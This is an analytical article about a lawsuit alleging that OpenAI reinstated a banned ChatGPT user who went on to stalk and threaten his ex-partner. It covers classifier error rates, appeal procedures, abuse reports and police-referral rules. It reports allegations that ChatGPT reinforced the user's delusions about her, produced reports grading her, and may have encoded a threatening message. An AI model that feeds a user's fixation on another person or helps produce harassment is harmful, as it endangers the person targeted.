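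A misreading probably fits the public evidence best. It would explain the subject matter, the odd label and the quick reversal, since a reviewer could see within minutes that the essays were not instructions for a weapon. OpenAI also had reason to expect such errors. The Decoder reports, citing the Journal, that executives told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers, and the user presented himself as one. But most of the public evidence about his account comes from what he chose to send people, and a single message about a nerve agent in his chat logs would outweigh all of it.

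### How often such flags are wrong

When a classifier looks for something rare, most of its flags can be wrong even if it is very accurate. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 out of 100 million accounts belong to dangerous people, and that a classifier flags 90% of those accounts and only one in 100,000 of the others. It would flag 90 dangerous accounts and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags (90 out of 1,090) would be right.

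Checking the flags helps a lot. Suppose a reviewer looks at every flagged account before OpenAI bans anyone, and judges 95% of them correctly. OpenAI would then ban about 86 dangerous accounts and 50 harmless ones, so roughly 63% of the bans would be right. The reviewer would also have cleared four or five dangerous accounts. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether a person checked this user's flag before the ban, so it is unclear whether his case is closer to the example with review or the one without.

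OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* gives some error rates for the two programs. Recall is the share of relevant material that a program catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

| Program | What it looks for | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Anything about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning model | Dangerous biology, in a deliberately difficult test | 83.8% | 64.7% |

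In that test, about one in three of the reasoning model's flags was wrong. OpenAI accepted this on purpose, explaining that it put recall ahead of precision and that its safeguards will sometimes block safe uses. A company this worried about missing one attacker will tolerate many false alarms. In June 2025, its safety head had said that the company needed "near perfection," as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

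The published rates don't apply directly to the user. OpenAI filled the difficult test with borderline questions and successful attempts, missed by an earlier version, to get around the safeguards. Ordinary conversations are easier to classify, which should raise precision, but far fewer of them are dangerous, which should lower it. The rates also describe decisions about individual pieces of text, where a wrong flag may block only a single answer. OpenAI gives no comparable figure for wrongful bans.

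The 8% in the invented example also isn't the chance that this user's flag was right, because he wasn't a typical customer. His conduct toward Doe is a reason to think he was more dangerous than most, but his subject matter made a false alarm more likely. Because he wrote so much about biology, his chats would have reached the reasoning model constantly, while most people's never would. If the model wrongly flagged one biology message in 10,000 (another invented figure), a person who sent 5,000 of them would have about a 39% chance of at least one false flag.

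That calculation unrealistically treats each error as independent. A program that misclassifies one essay about suffocating fetuses will probably misclassify the next. OpenAI's email referred to "ongoing activity," which could mean a sustained interest in weapons or, equally, the same error repeated many times.

### Whether the arrest proves the flag right

Doe's lawyers treat the user's arrest as confirmation that the flag was correct. In their request for an emergency order, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, they also cite the finding that the user was incompetent to stand trial.

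The charges fit the category loosely at best. A person can make a bomb threat without having a bomb or knowing how to build one, and an assault with a deadly weapon may endanger only one person. Incompetence to stand trial is unrelated to weapons.

Even if the user really had built a bomb, that would not prove the flag right unless the flagged messages were connected to it. OpenAI's warning was correct if those messages were about explosives or places he wanted to attack, but right only by coincidence if they were about oxygen levels during pregnancy. Acting on the warning might have made people safer even then.

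An intermediate possibility is that the flag was wrong about weapons but still picked up a sign of trouble. The user believed that he had discovered suffocation on an enormous scale and that the medical industry was hiding it. Those beliefs may have filled the essays that set off the classifier and also led him to make threats months later. People who write obsessively about hidden mass death may be more dangerous than average, but OpenAI would have needed to consider his state of mind when reading the messages to notice this.

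The arrest makes it somewhat more likely that he had typed something about weapons. In the invented example, 8% of flags were right. If people flagged for real weapons content were twice as likely to face charges like his as people flagged by mistake, the charges would raise the chance that his flag was right from 8% to about 15%. A much larger increase would be hard to justify, because his paranoia and his fixation on Doe already made an arrest fairly likely, whatever he had asked ChatGPT about weapons.

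## How does OpenAI monitor accounts and review its own bans?

OpenAI does not seem to have published a full description of how it handled weapons bans in August 2025. The closest available sources are a report on its European practices in 2024, a blog post from the week of the ban, and several policy pages from 2026. They all describe much the same process. Software flags an account, a trained person looks at it, OpenAI decides whether to ban the customer, and the customer can appeal. OpenAI is vaguer about who the reviewers are and how much of an account they read, and Doe's allegation about the reviewer depends on both.

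### From the flag to the ban

In early November 2022, before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications and instead used "a combination of automated and manual methods" to catch violations, according to the changelog of its usage policies. By October 2025, its classifiers were checking text, images and audio in real time, OpenAI wrote in a paper on user safety.

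The document closest in date to the ban is OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post mainly about users in emotional distress. OpenAI published it on 26 August 2025, two days before it banned Doe's ex-boyfriend. OpenAI wrote that when it detected people planning to harm others, it sent their conversations to "a small team trained on our usage policies" that had the authority to ban accounts.

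In the same week, OpenAI was telling the public that people judged its most worrying users. But the August post may not describe how OpenAI handled this user. He lost his account over weapons, and OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent had described separate monitoring for biological weapons, with its own classifiers and expert reviewers. That monitoring would cover someone who asks how to culture anthrax with no victim in mind, while the system in the August post would cover someone planning to stab a neighbor. OpenAI has not explained whether both systems send cases to the same team.

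OpenAI also admitted in the post that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how severe a message was, and said it was adjusting their thresholds. This admission was about answers that ChatGPT should have blocked, not about bans. A company that finds its classifiers too lax will tend to make them stricter, which causes more false alarms, but there is no evidence that this affected the weapons classifier.

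The European report is less specific but covers more kinds of violation. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to disclose how they moderate content. In its report for 2024, OpenAI says violations that can end an account are "typically a result of manual review by human agents." An automated system keeps a history of each account's violations, sends warnings, and can cut off repeat offenders. The report covers only European customers during part of 2024, but OpenAI had little obvious reason to use a different process for Californians a few months later.

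This is hard to reconcile with the complaint, in which Edelson PC attributes the ban to an automated system. If OpenAI was following the practice it described for 2024, a person had probably confirmed the violation before the ban, and the original ban had a better basis than Doe's lawyers claim. The main alternative is an automatic ban for repeated violations. OpenAI's phrase "ongoing activity" fits that explanation, although Doe's lawyers describe no earlier warnings.

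OpenAI described this process most fully in its 28 April 2026 statement on community safety. Trained staff assess a flagged account or conversation in context, including the surrounding messages and any pattern of behavior over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review, or find a violation. If the violation warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately, and it may close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

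OpenAI published that statement nineteen days after Doe sued, so it is weak evidence of what reviewers did the previous August. It is also firmer than OpenAI's policy page. *Transparency & content moderation*, which OpenAI updated six days later, says only that its team "may review flagged content." Lawyers often write "may" out of caution, so both descriptions could be accurate, but a customer can't tell from them whether a person checks every flag before a ban.

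OpenAI also doesn't commit to telling people why it banned them. On the same page, it says only that it may notify them "with details and reasons." As far as Doe has been able to show, it gave her ex-boyfriend a category and nothing more. A developer in Kazakhstan, who lost access on 30 March 2026, complained in *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning* that OpenAI had not named any policy. Being brief is reasonable, because telling an attacker which message set off the classifier would help him avoid it next time. But it means innocent customers have to appeal without knowing what they are supposed to have done.

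### Who the reviewers are

OpenAI calls its reviewers "human agents," "trained personnel" and a "small team." It doesn't say in these documents whether they are employees. Edelson PC assumes they are, writing that OpenAI's safety systems deactivated the account "before its employees restored it."

OpenAI wrote in the 2024 European report that "internal experts" regularly check the agents' work and give them more training. This is a small hint that the agents are contractors working under OpenAI's supervision, but the description would fit junior employees working under senior ones just as well.

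Two ChatGPT users made a more direct allegation in September 2026. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they filed a proposed class action (a suit on behalf of a large group of people) accusing OpenAI of misleading customers about privacy by letting "strangers" at third-party companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. Even if this is true, the reviews may have little to do with bans, because AI companies also pay outsiders to read chats for other purposes, such as rating a model's answers. The suit makes it somewhat more plausible that a contractor handled the user's appeal, but it isn't evidence about his case.

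Support agents are a different group, and some of them are AI. The developer in Kazakhstan reported answering questions from an "AI support agent" before OpenAI refused the appeal. In the 2026 forum exchange about manual review, human support staff attributed the decision to a specialized team. Support seems mostly to pass on decisions that others have made.

What the reviewer could see matters more to Doe's allegation than who employed the reviewer. In April 2026 OpenAI wrote that its reviewers' "access to user information is limited" and subject to confidentiality rules. If the same was true in August 2025, the person who restored the account may not have been able to search it freely and find the reports about Doe. That would conflict with the complaint, which describes a reviewer who had the whole account open. However, it is unknown how strict the limit was, and by 2026 at least, reviewers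 were supposed to look at a user's behavior over time as well as the flagged message.

### How an appeal works

OpenAI added an appeal mechanism to its terms of service in November 2023, according to *OpenAI tightens security and adds appeal mechanism for suspended accounts* (Bai, 2023). In the European report for 2024, OpenAI wrote that it generally lets people appeal account terminations and that "a human agent" reviews the appeals.

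That sentence is the best published support for Doe's claim that a person restored the account, and stronger than anything in the emails. OpenAI qualified its description of bans with "typically," but it made no exception for appeals. The same sentence implies that a person refused the user's first appeal. If a person also approved the ban, people made three decisions about the account in about two days, and the first two went against the user.

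Some customers don't believe that a human reads their appeals. *False-Positive Deactivation & Instant Appeal Auto-Rejection Bug* calls it "mathematically impossible" for anyone to have reviewed a long account history so quickly. That may be true of the whole history, but a reviewer could finish in minutes by reading only the flagged messages. OpenAI seems to handle some cases at about that speed. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that a median response time of "0 Hours" in its data means between one and thirty minutes. The "33 min technical review" that Doe's ex-boyfriend complained about may have been fairly ordinary.

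OpenAI has changed how people submit appeals. In May 2026 they could write to its trust and safety address or contact support. Doe had sent her November report to that same address and one other. By 29 July, when OpenAI updated its content moderation page (in Italian, *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*), it was directing people to a form, with additional routes for customers in the United Kingdom, Australia and Brazil. Its current help page tells customers to use the link in the email announcing the ban.

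OpenAI explains how to file an appeal more clearly than how it decides one. It does not say in these documents whether a new reviewer hears the appeal, how sure a reviewer must be before lifting a ban, or how a customer can get a second hearing if the refusal rules out further appeals. In April 2026 OpenAI wrote that it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome." Read literally, this means checking the earlier decision rather than making a new one, but it is probably just loose wording.

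When an appeal succeeds, OpenAI says it "will reverse the enforcement action." It mentions no trial period or closer monitoring for the restored account, and nothing in its published process suggests that the user will face restrictions or receive a warning. Doe's lawyers allege that this user got his account back without restriction or warning.

His missing Pro subscription was more likely a side effect of the ban than a deliberate restriction. OpenAI had a similar problem on 5 June 2026, when a fault led it to suspend accounts wrongly. According to IsDown's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), the company restored people's access but also had to deal with problems with their subscriptions and credits. If billing was also separate from access in August 2025, lifting the ban would not automatically have restored the subscription.

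### Wrongful bans and wrongful reinstatements

An appeal system can fail by keeping a harmless person out or by letting a dangerous one back in. If reviewers demand more proof of innocence, they will let fewer dangerous people back in but keep more harmless people out.

In the invented example from the discussion of false positives, OpenAI banned 86 dangerous accounts and 50 harmless ones. Suppose all 136 people appeal. A strict reviewer might restore 50% of the harmless accounts and 5% of the dangerous ones, and a lenient reviewer 90% and 20%. A reviewer who reads more of each account or knows more about weapons might restore 90% of the harmless accounts and still only 5% of the dangerous ones.

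| Reviewer | Harmless accounts still banned | Dangerous accounts restored | Share of bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 25 | 4 | 21% |
| Lenient | 5 | 17 | 46% |
| Better informed | 5 | 4 | 36% |

Replacing the strict reviewer with the lenient one restores the accounts of 20 more harmless people and 13 more dangerous ones. That is an improvement only if a wrongful reinstatement is less than about one and a half times as bad as a wrongful ban, and for mass casualty weapons it is surely much worse than that. If OpenAI considers a wrongful reinstatement 99 times as bad, it should restore an account only when it is at least 99% sure that the person is harmless, because at 99% the two mistakes have equal expected harm.

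That is a high standard, but a reviewer could still meet it quickly. If the flagged messages were plainly about snoring and oxygen levels, a biologist might be 99% sure after ten minutes that they weren't about a weapon. Being sure that the user was harmless in every other way would take much longer. If the messages were ambiguous, deciding after ten minutes would be reckless. A reversal within a day is consistent with either case.

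A reversal also doesn't show that the second decision was wrong. In the example, about 14% of the strict reviewer's reversals are mistakes, compared with 27% of the lenient reviewer's and 8% of the better-informed one's, though these numbers are invented and could easily overstate the reviewers' accuracy. Doe's lawyers need to show that this particular reversal was careless, and its speed is poor evidence of that.

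What the user wrote in his second appeal could matter more. OpenAI says that it may reassess a case if the customer provides additional information. Reversing its decision was sensible if he explained his research and the explanation matched the flagged messages, but not if a reviewer simply gave in to his insistence. His sincerity would have been a bad guide in either case, because a deluded man who believes he is saving lives will sincerely write much the same appeal as a real medical researcher.

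OpenAI can partly avoid the trade-off by keeping an account closed while a specialist looks at it. An innocent customer would lose a few days' access, which is a small nuisance compared with the harm the rule exists to prevent. This is the best argument that OpenAI moved too fast, and it holds even if the flag turns out to have been false. It is weaker if a specialist had already looked at the account.

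OpenAI has since made more use of penalties less severe than a ban. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) describes plans for ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when someone seems fixated on violence. If this happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account. OpenAI's current help page covers these suspensions separately from permanent closures. Suspensions would suit a user who worries a reviewer without clearly breaking a rule, though an automated suspension can be mistaken, just as a ban can.

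### Figures on bans and reversals

OpenAI does not appear to have published a worldwide total for bans, appeals or reversals. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives the number of child-safety reports it made (126,597 in the first half of 2026) and lists government requests for data, but does not give the number of accounts it has closed. OpenAI does release data on moderation and complaints in the EU, in spreadsheets that accompany its annual reports. Those cover EU customers, so they would not include a Silicon Valley entrepreneur's ban. In the cover letter for 2025, OpenAI says it counts warnings as suspensions, which makes it harder to work out how many people lost access.

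More data should arrive soon, but probably too late to help with this case. OpenAI will publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). The report will cover the second half of 2026, almost a year after the user's ban, and OpenAI's announcement gave no count of accounts banned or paused, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

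Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, does publish totals. According to its *System Trust and Reporting*, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals. In the second half of 2025, the period of the Doe ban, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3% of the number of appeals. About 3.5% of banned users appealed in each period.

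The rise from 3% to 10% could mean that Anthropic started banning people more carelessly, but it could equally mean that reviewers became more generous or better at spotting mistakes. The totals also combine serious misuse with less serious violations, such as using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. They show that reversed bans are not unusual in this industry, but not how often a reversed weapons ban is a mistake.

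Larger platforms reverse themselves even more often. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed under the Digital Services Act. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calculated a rate of 39.1% for very large platforms in the second half of 2025, ranging from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the clothing retailer SHEIN. Many of these decisions were about posts and product listings, where a wrongful reinstatement usually does little harm, so platforms can be lenient. If a company reversed weapons bans at SHEIN's rate, either its classifier or its appeals team would be performing very badly.

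### Whether a flag survives reinstatement

OpenAI keeps some record of past violations. It wrote in its 2024 European report that its automated system tracked each account's history, and it now lists "past or repeat violations" among the factors that affect a penalty. OpenAI doesn't say in either place what happens to a recorded violation if it later decides that there was none.

After a reviewer overturns a flag, OpenAI could delete it, keep it unchanged, or keep it with a note that it was overturned. Deleting it is fairest to someone whom a classifier has misread, because a flag kept unchanged could count against him the next time. A note seems the best choice. The software that counts violations could ignore the overturned flag, while a person investigating a later complaint could still see it and check whether the first reviewer had missed something. Whether OpenAI does this is unknown,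 and Doe's lawyers have no document that shows what remained on the account after 29 August.

It is also unclear whether anyone would have looked for an earlier ban. OpenAI says that automated systems and "a trained team of experts" review reports of problematic content on ChatGPT. Its cover letter for 2025 describes cases in which reviewers found a different violation from the one reported and acted on that instead. But they found those violations in the content, and OpenAI doesn't say that reviewers also check whether it has previously banned the person who produced it.

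OpenAI's reporting tools are poorly suited to stalking. OpenAI invites people to report a chat that someone has shared with them, or to fill in a form about content. A stalking victim often knows who is responsible but has never seen the chats, so she can report only the person. To act on her report, a reviewer would have to find the account and look through it, and OpenAI says it limits that kind of access.

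OpenAI mentions past violations only as a factor in choosing a penalty. If reviewers check an account's history only at that stage, the old weapons flag could have led to a harsher penalty, but only after someone had concluded from Doe's report that the user had broken a rule.

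## What further warnings did OpenAI receive?

In paragraph 69 of her complaint, Doe alleges that OpenAI had received "three separate signals" about the user by 13 November 2025: the flag, a series of strange emails from the user and, third, her own Notice of Abuse.

The flag was about weapons, the emails mostly revealed the user's state of mind, and only the Notice came from a victim. An employee who saw all three together would have had much more reason to worry than one who saw only one. The filings don't show that anyone at OpenAI saw all three together.

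### The user's emails after the reinstatement

The user began complaining almost as soon as OpenAI restored his account. His Pro subscription was still missing, so he asked the Trust and Safety Team, which handles misuse, to explain the ban and give him "monetary credit." He also said OpenAI's standard apology fell short of the "rigor" of his "scientific oversight." His wording was pompous, but any customer who had wrongly lost a paid account might ask for money.

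Two days later he wrote again and linked to one of the reports that scored Doe at 26%. Its title contained her name. He called the report "AI scientific research" and said the idea came from "the greatest relational abuse I have ever been subjected to."

Doe says this gave OpenAI "direct notice" that he was targeting her, and that anyone reading it would immediately have understood his fixation. That is too strong, because he did not name her in the passage her lawyers quote. An agent would have had to open the link to learn who she was, and one dealing with a missing subscription had little reason to. An agent who did open it would have found that a customer had used ChatGPT to grade a woman he accused of abusing him. That is unpleasant, but people often ask chatbots about their exes, and in the quoted passage he did not say that he had sent the report to anyone else. The agent might have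 noticed a fixation, but stalking would have been much harder to spot.

OpenAI answered on 31 August. It told the user to make sure he had logged in to the right account, asked for a screen recording if the problem continued, and promised to "work together" with him on a solution. Doe's lawyers complain that OpenAI ignored the substance of his emails, but he sent the most alarming one in response to this advice.

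He wrote, "I NEED HELP VERY FAST, PLEASE. PLEASE CALL ME!" and called it "a matter of life or death." He said that his work saved lives and that he was writing 215 scientific papers "so fast I don't even have time to read." He then pasted in the list of his research files, adding comments in capitals to some.

He seems to have meant "life or death" as a claim that people would die without his work, and probably not as a threat, though an agent could also have wondered whether he was suicidal. The remark about the papers is a clearer sign of illness, since serious researchers do not usually boast that they have no time to read their own work. He had also complained about the weapons ban in the same exchange, so the agent could learn about it without searching his account.

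A careful agent should have passed these emails to someone who deals with users in distress. OpenAI had published a post about such users that week. Doe's lawyers say the Trust and Safety Team handled the exchange, although the 31 August reply reads like ordinary technical support. If the team did handle it, it had even less excuse for missing the signs. The lawyers do not quote any answer to the "life or death" email.

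But the emails justified a closer look at the user, not an immediate ban. Being ill or grandiose doesn't break any rule, and closing accounts for that would punish many harmless people. The emails also revealed little about the danger to Doe. Of the file titles her lawyers reproduce, only "Faked Fear vs. Genuine Fear in Relationships" is about relationships, and it seems ominous mainly to someone who already knows what happened to her.

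### The Notice of Abuse

On 13 November, 76 days after the reinstatement, the user sent OpenAI an email with the subject line "CRIMINAL_DISCOVERY" and blind-copied Doe. He wrote that the medical industry had filled more than a century of literature with false claims about breathing, and that the evidence was on OpenAI's platform. He said he wanted OpenAI to take note "at the highest levels" because government agencies would not answer him.

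Later that day, Doe forwarded the email to the Trust and Safety Team and customer support addresses he had used. She gave his name and email address and called him her "ex-boyfriend and stalker." She wrote that he had spent seven months using ChatGPT to humiliate her, and that her managers and his family had received his psychological "scoring system" about her.

She blamed the volume of material that ChatGPT let him produce and the authoritative look of the documents, which confirmed his delusions and made his behavior "more extreme and unpredictable." She asked OpenAI to ban him permanently and offered to discuss the matter immediately and provide documents.

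This was a much better warning than the user's emails because Doe described a specific kind of misuse and told OpenAI whose account to examine. OpenAI could have searched that account for her name, and if he had made dozens of reports about her there, the search would probably have found them within minutes. A vindictive ex could invent a complaint to get somebody banned, but OpenAI could have checked the account instead of relying on Doe's word.

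The passages of her message that her lawyers reproduce report no threat of violence and do not mention the August ban, although the user had copied her on emails about it. She also could not point to the chat titled "Violence list expansion," because she had not yet noticed it in his screenshot. An agent who read only her message would have seen a serious complaint of harassment, with no hint of weapons. OpenAI had to look up the account's history to connect her complaint to the weapons flag.

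Cases like hers were also less familiar at the time. Harrison Dupré mentions a Pennsylvania man who was indicted in December 2025 for stalking at least 11 women while ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. In February 2026 her publication, Futurism, reported at least ten cases in which a chatbot had encouraged someone's fixation on another person. Doe wrote to OpenAI before either report, but an agent can recognize stalking without a precedent if the victim identifies it as stalking.

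### OpenAI's reply

An OpenAI agent replied the next day from the company's support address. The agent called the report "extremely serious and troubling," wrote that OpenAI strictly prohibits using its services for harassment or stalking, and said it was "carefully reviewing the information provided." The agent signed with a first name only and gave no contact details. Doe says she never heard from the company again.

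Her lawyers stress that the reply did not come from the Trust and Safety Team. This is weak evidence that the team never saw her report, since support could have passed it on. The agent's promise of a careful review is equally weak evidence that a review took place, since OpenAI had also told the user in a stock letter in August that it had reviewed his account "carefully".

In paragraph 3 of the complaint, the lawyers also say OpenAI promised to take "appropriate action." They leave this promise out of paragraph 56, where they describe the reply in detail. It reappears in Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026), which cites the copy of the reply that Doe filed as an exhibit, so the words are probably genuine. But the lawyers do not quote the rest of the sentence in either document. OpenAI may have promised appropriate action only if it found a violation, in which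 case it could have kept its promise by reviewing the account and doing nothing. Harrison Dupré describes only a promise to look into the matter.

If OpenAI was as silent as Doe says, its failure to ask her any questions is the hardest part of its response to defend. It may have had a good reason not to tell her what it decided, because it owes its users some privacy, but it could still have asked her for evidence. She had offered documents, and a copy of one report would have let the agent check part of her story without opening the user's account.

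### The rules on harassment and profiling

The agent was right that OpenAI prohibited this conduct. Doe's lawyers quote bans on harassment, profiling people and "social scoring" from the October 2025 policy, which had taken effect fifteen days before she wrote. OpenAI had posted the wording by 3 October, and the same bans remain in the policy that took effect on 20 November 2026.

Two research papers on AI safety appear to reproduce parts of the older policy, which still applied in August. *ARES* (2026) includes a rule against sharing output from "our services" to "bully, harass, defame" or otherwise harm others. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a ban on classifying people by their social behavior or personal traits when this leads to "detrimental or unfavorable treatment." The list of rules containing that ban opens with an instruction to comply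 with applicable laws. The text probably dates from January 2025, when OpenAI updated its policy to clarify "prohibitions under applicable laws," according to its changelog.

If it does, the user was probably breaking the rules in August too. Sending people ChatGPT's output to discredit Doe is almost exactly what the older harassment rule prohibited.

However, the older rule was about what people did with the output. An employee reviewing the account in August could have seen any reports he made there, but would not have known that he emailed them to other people unless he had told ChatGPT. Doe supplied that missing information in November by telling OpenAI who had received the reports.

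The rule on social scoring fits Doe's report less well. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* lists social scoring among the practices that European law forbids. The obvious targets are organizations that score people and treat them worse as a result. Read literally, the October version would also stop a customer from asking ChatGPT whether a boss is a narcissist, and OpenAI surely does not ban people for that. Doe's lawyers don't need this rule, because the ban on harassment covers what she reported.

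### The threats from November to January

The user's messages became more menacing after Doe's report. Doe describes five of them, and her lawyers specifically connect one to ChatGPT.

| Date | Message | Specific link to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2025 | Voicemail accusing Doe of harming "young people" | None |
| 30 December 2025 | Voicemail asking if she was alive or if someone had put her "6 feet under" | None |
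| 31 December 2025 | Voicemail warning that she did "not have much time" to get out with her "legs intact" | None |
| 31 December 2025, later that day | Encoded message to Doe and members of her family about her disappearance | Doe alleges that he used ChatGPT to encode it |
| 6 January 2026 | Text message: "Who is going to kill you?" | None |

Doe's lawyers present all five under a heading about death threats "Enabled Through ChatGPT." They allege in paragraph 3 that ChatGPT "encouraged" his death threats, but they quote no output in which it did so. For the voicemails and the text message, they argue only generally that GPT-4o kept reinforcing his belief that Doe was to blame. They may be right, given how long he had relied on it, but he could have left the voicemails without ChatGPT.

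He encoded the other message in Base64, a standard way of rewriting data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Decoded, the message said that Doe "has since disappeared and I have no evidence she was alive today." Base64 hides a message from a casual glance, but anyone can reverse it with free tools, and the user told the recipients to paste it into "any AI" to read it. ChatGPT therefore gave him little he could not have got elsewhere. The lawyers do not explain in the complaint or the application how Doe knows that he used ChatGPT for the encoding. His chat logs should show whether he did.

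They complain that no safeguard stopped him. But on its own, the sentence could come from someone worried about a missing person, and a classifier might reasonably let it through. It reads as a threat because a man Doe had reported as her stalker sent it to her and her family on the same day he left a voicemail about her legs.

OpenAI probably didn't know about the voicemail, since the filings describe no further report from Doe until her lawyers contacted the company in April. But it had received her Notice almost seven weeks earlier. If OpenAI had recorded on the account that the user was accused of stalking Doe, there would have been much better reason for a safeguard that used this record to stop a message about her disappearance.

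### Whether OpenAI did nothing

Doe's lawyers write in the complaint that OpenAI "did nothing" about her report. Edelson PC repeats the phrase in the introduction to the application. But in the statement of facts, where it cites Doe's sworn declaration, the firm writes that OpenAI "took no action she could see." Doe can testify only to this weaker claim, because OpenAI could, without her knowing, have reviewed the account and found no violation, warned the user, or suspended him for a few days.

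OpenAI evidently did not impose a lasting ban. Edelson PC says the account was "active and unrestricted" until the firm demanded action in April 2026. Harrison Dupré reports that OpenAI then told the San Francisco Standard it had "identified and suspended relevant user accounts," which it would not have needed to do if they were already closed. If the user did encode his message with ChatGPT, he also still had access on 31 December.

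"Unrestricted" is harder to establish, because Doe could not see whether OpenAI had warned the user or limited what he could do. Some indirect evidence suggests it had done neither. He had complained bitterly about the August ban and copied Doe on his complaints. He might well have done the same after a new penalty, and her lawyers mention no such email. But he may not have copied her on everything, and a mild warning might not have provoked him.

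A reviewer may have read the reports about Doe and wrongly judged them acceptable, which would be an error about one user. Her Notice may instead have sat in a support queue without anyone opening the account, which would suggest that other victims' reports could go unread too. Edelson PC asked the court for early access to OpenAI's records on the Notice. Those records should show whether anyone looked at the account after 13 November.

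## When does OpenAI alert police or people at risk?

Banning the user would not have alerted Doe, the police or anyone else to him. Edelson PC objects to the reinstatement and, in its application for the emergency order, also says OpenAI failed to warn Doe or anyone else that it had flagged the user. The firm also alleges, "on information and belief," that OpenAI gave prosecutors no help after his arrest.

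OpenAI had not promised to warn Doe. Its published rule in August 2025 was that it might report some dangerous users to the police. It has since widened that rule and explained the change after a mass shooting in Canada, but no published version provides for warning the person in danger.

### The test in August 2025

OpenAI stated its rule in a post on users in distress two days before the ban. If reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others," it said, "we may refer it to law enforcement." It said it was not referring people who were a danger only to themselves, because of the "uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions."

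This narrow test excludes a plan to attack someone next year, because the harm isn't imminent, and a campaign to ruin someone's reputation, because the harm isn't physical. Even when a user met every condition, the word "may" left OpenAI free not to report them.

Nothing public shows that Doe's ex-boyfriend met the test on 29 August. His reports about her were cruel, but on their own they threatened her reputation, not her safety. If the flagged messages were about a weapon, OpenAI should have considered a referral, although it was apparently banning people over poison and bioweapon queries that summer without reporting them. He might also have met the test if the chat titled "Violence list expansion" existed by then and was a list of people.

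Doe's Notice of Abuse in November gave OpenAI good reason to ban him, but probably not to call the police, because the explicit threats came later, in voicemails and a text message that OpenAI could not see. The encoded message of 31 December about her disappearance may be an exception. If he wrote it with ChatGPT, a reviewer who read it alongside her Notice might have found an imminent threat.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

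In June 2025, about two months before it banned this user, OpenAI banned a teenager in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

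OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the earlier decision in a 26 February letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of artificial intelligence. According to the letter, an automated system detected the account, and OpenAI sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the teenager had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned her but "did not identify credible and imminent planning," which was its threshold for telling the police.

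The decision not to alert the police was apparently controversial inside OpenAI. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the flagged chats contained graphic descriptions of mass violence. Staff discussed telling the police, but company leaders decided against it. If this is right, OpenAI misjudged the risk after considering it, rather than failing to read the warning.

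OpenAI never lifted the ban, but the teenager opened a second account. The company's system for spotting banned users who come back missed her. According to O'Leary, OpenAI discovered the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

The attack came eight months after the ban, so OpenAI may have been right in June that no attack was imminent. But a person can describe a massacre in June, settle on a plan in December and carry it out in February. A test that requires imminence will miss such a person unless somebody keeps monitoring that person, and OpenAI could not monitor an account it didn't know about.

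Sam Altman later told the town he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police. Solomon said there was "of course a failure" (Taylor, 2026, *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge*).

### What OpenAI changed

In the letter, O'Leary disclosed that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria. It had asked experts in mental health, behavior and law enforcement "several months ago" to help refine them. The new criteria recognize that someone planning violence may not mention a target, a method and a time to ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it discovered it today.

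OpenAI also made four commitments to Canada:

- to keep strengthening its referral criteria with the government and outside experts
- to set up direct contacts with Canadian police
- to direct distressed users to help in their own region
- to get better at detecting banned users who open new accounts, and to review the thresholds of its automated systems periodically

OpenAI loosened its criteria months before the letter, though O'Leary doesn't say exactly when. The looser criteria may have been in force when Doe reported the user on 13 November. OpenAI published the stricter wording in August, so the change probably came after the user got his account back.

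In its April 2026 statement on community safety, OpenAI wrote that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others." This rule is firmer than the August 2025 version, which used "may refer" instead of "notify," and broader, because it no longer specifies serious physical harm. Before a referral, OpenAI investigates the case further using unpublished "structured criteria." The April wording seems to be the current rule, since *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) still relies on it when describing OpenAI's safety announcement of 30 October.

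The published rule still doesn't reliably predict what OpenAI will do. It requires an imminent risk, yet OpenAI says it would now report an account whose owner attacked eight months later, so the company must be reading "imminent" loosely or giving more weight to how serious the violence would be. It is also unclear whether "harm" covers stalking, since OpenAI discusses referrals almost entirely in terms of violence. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* accepts that privacy is a real concern but criticizes OpenAI for revealing so little about the system it relies on.

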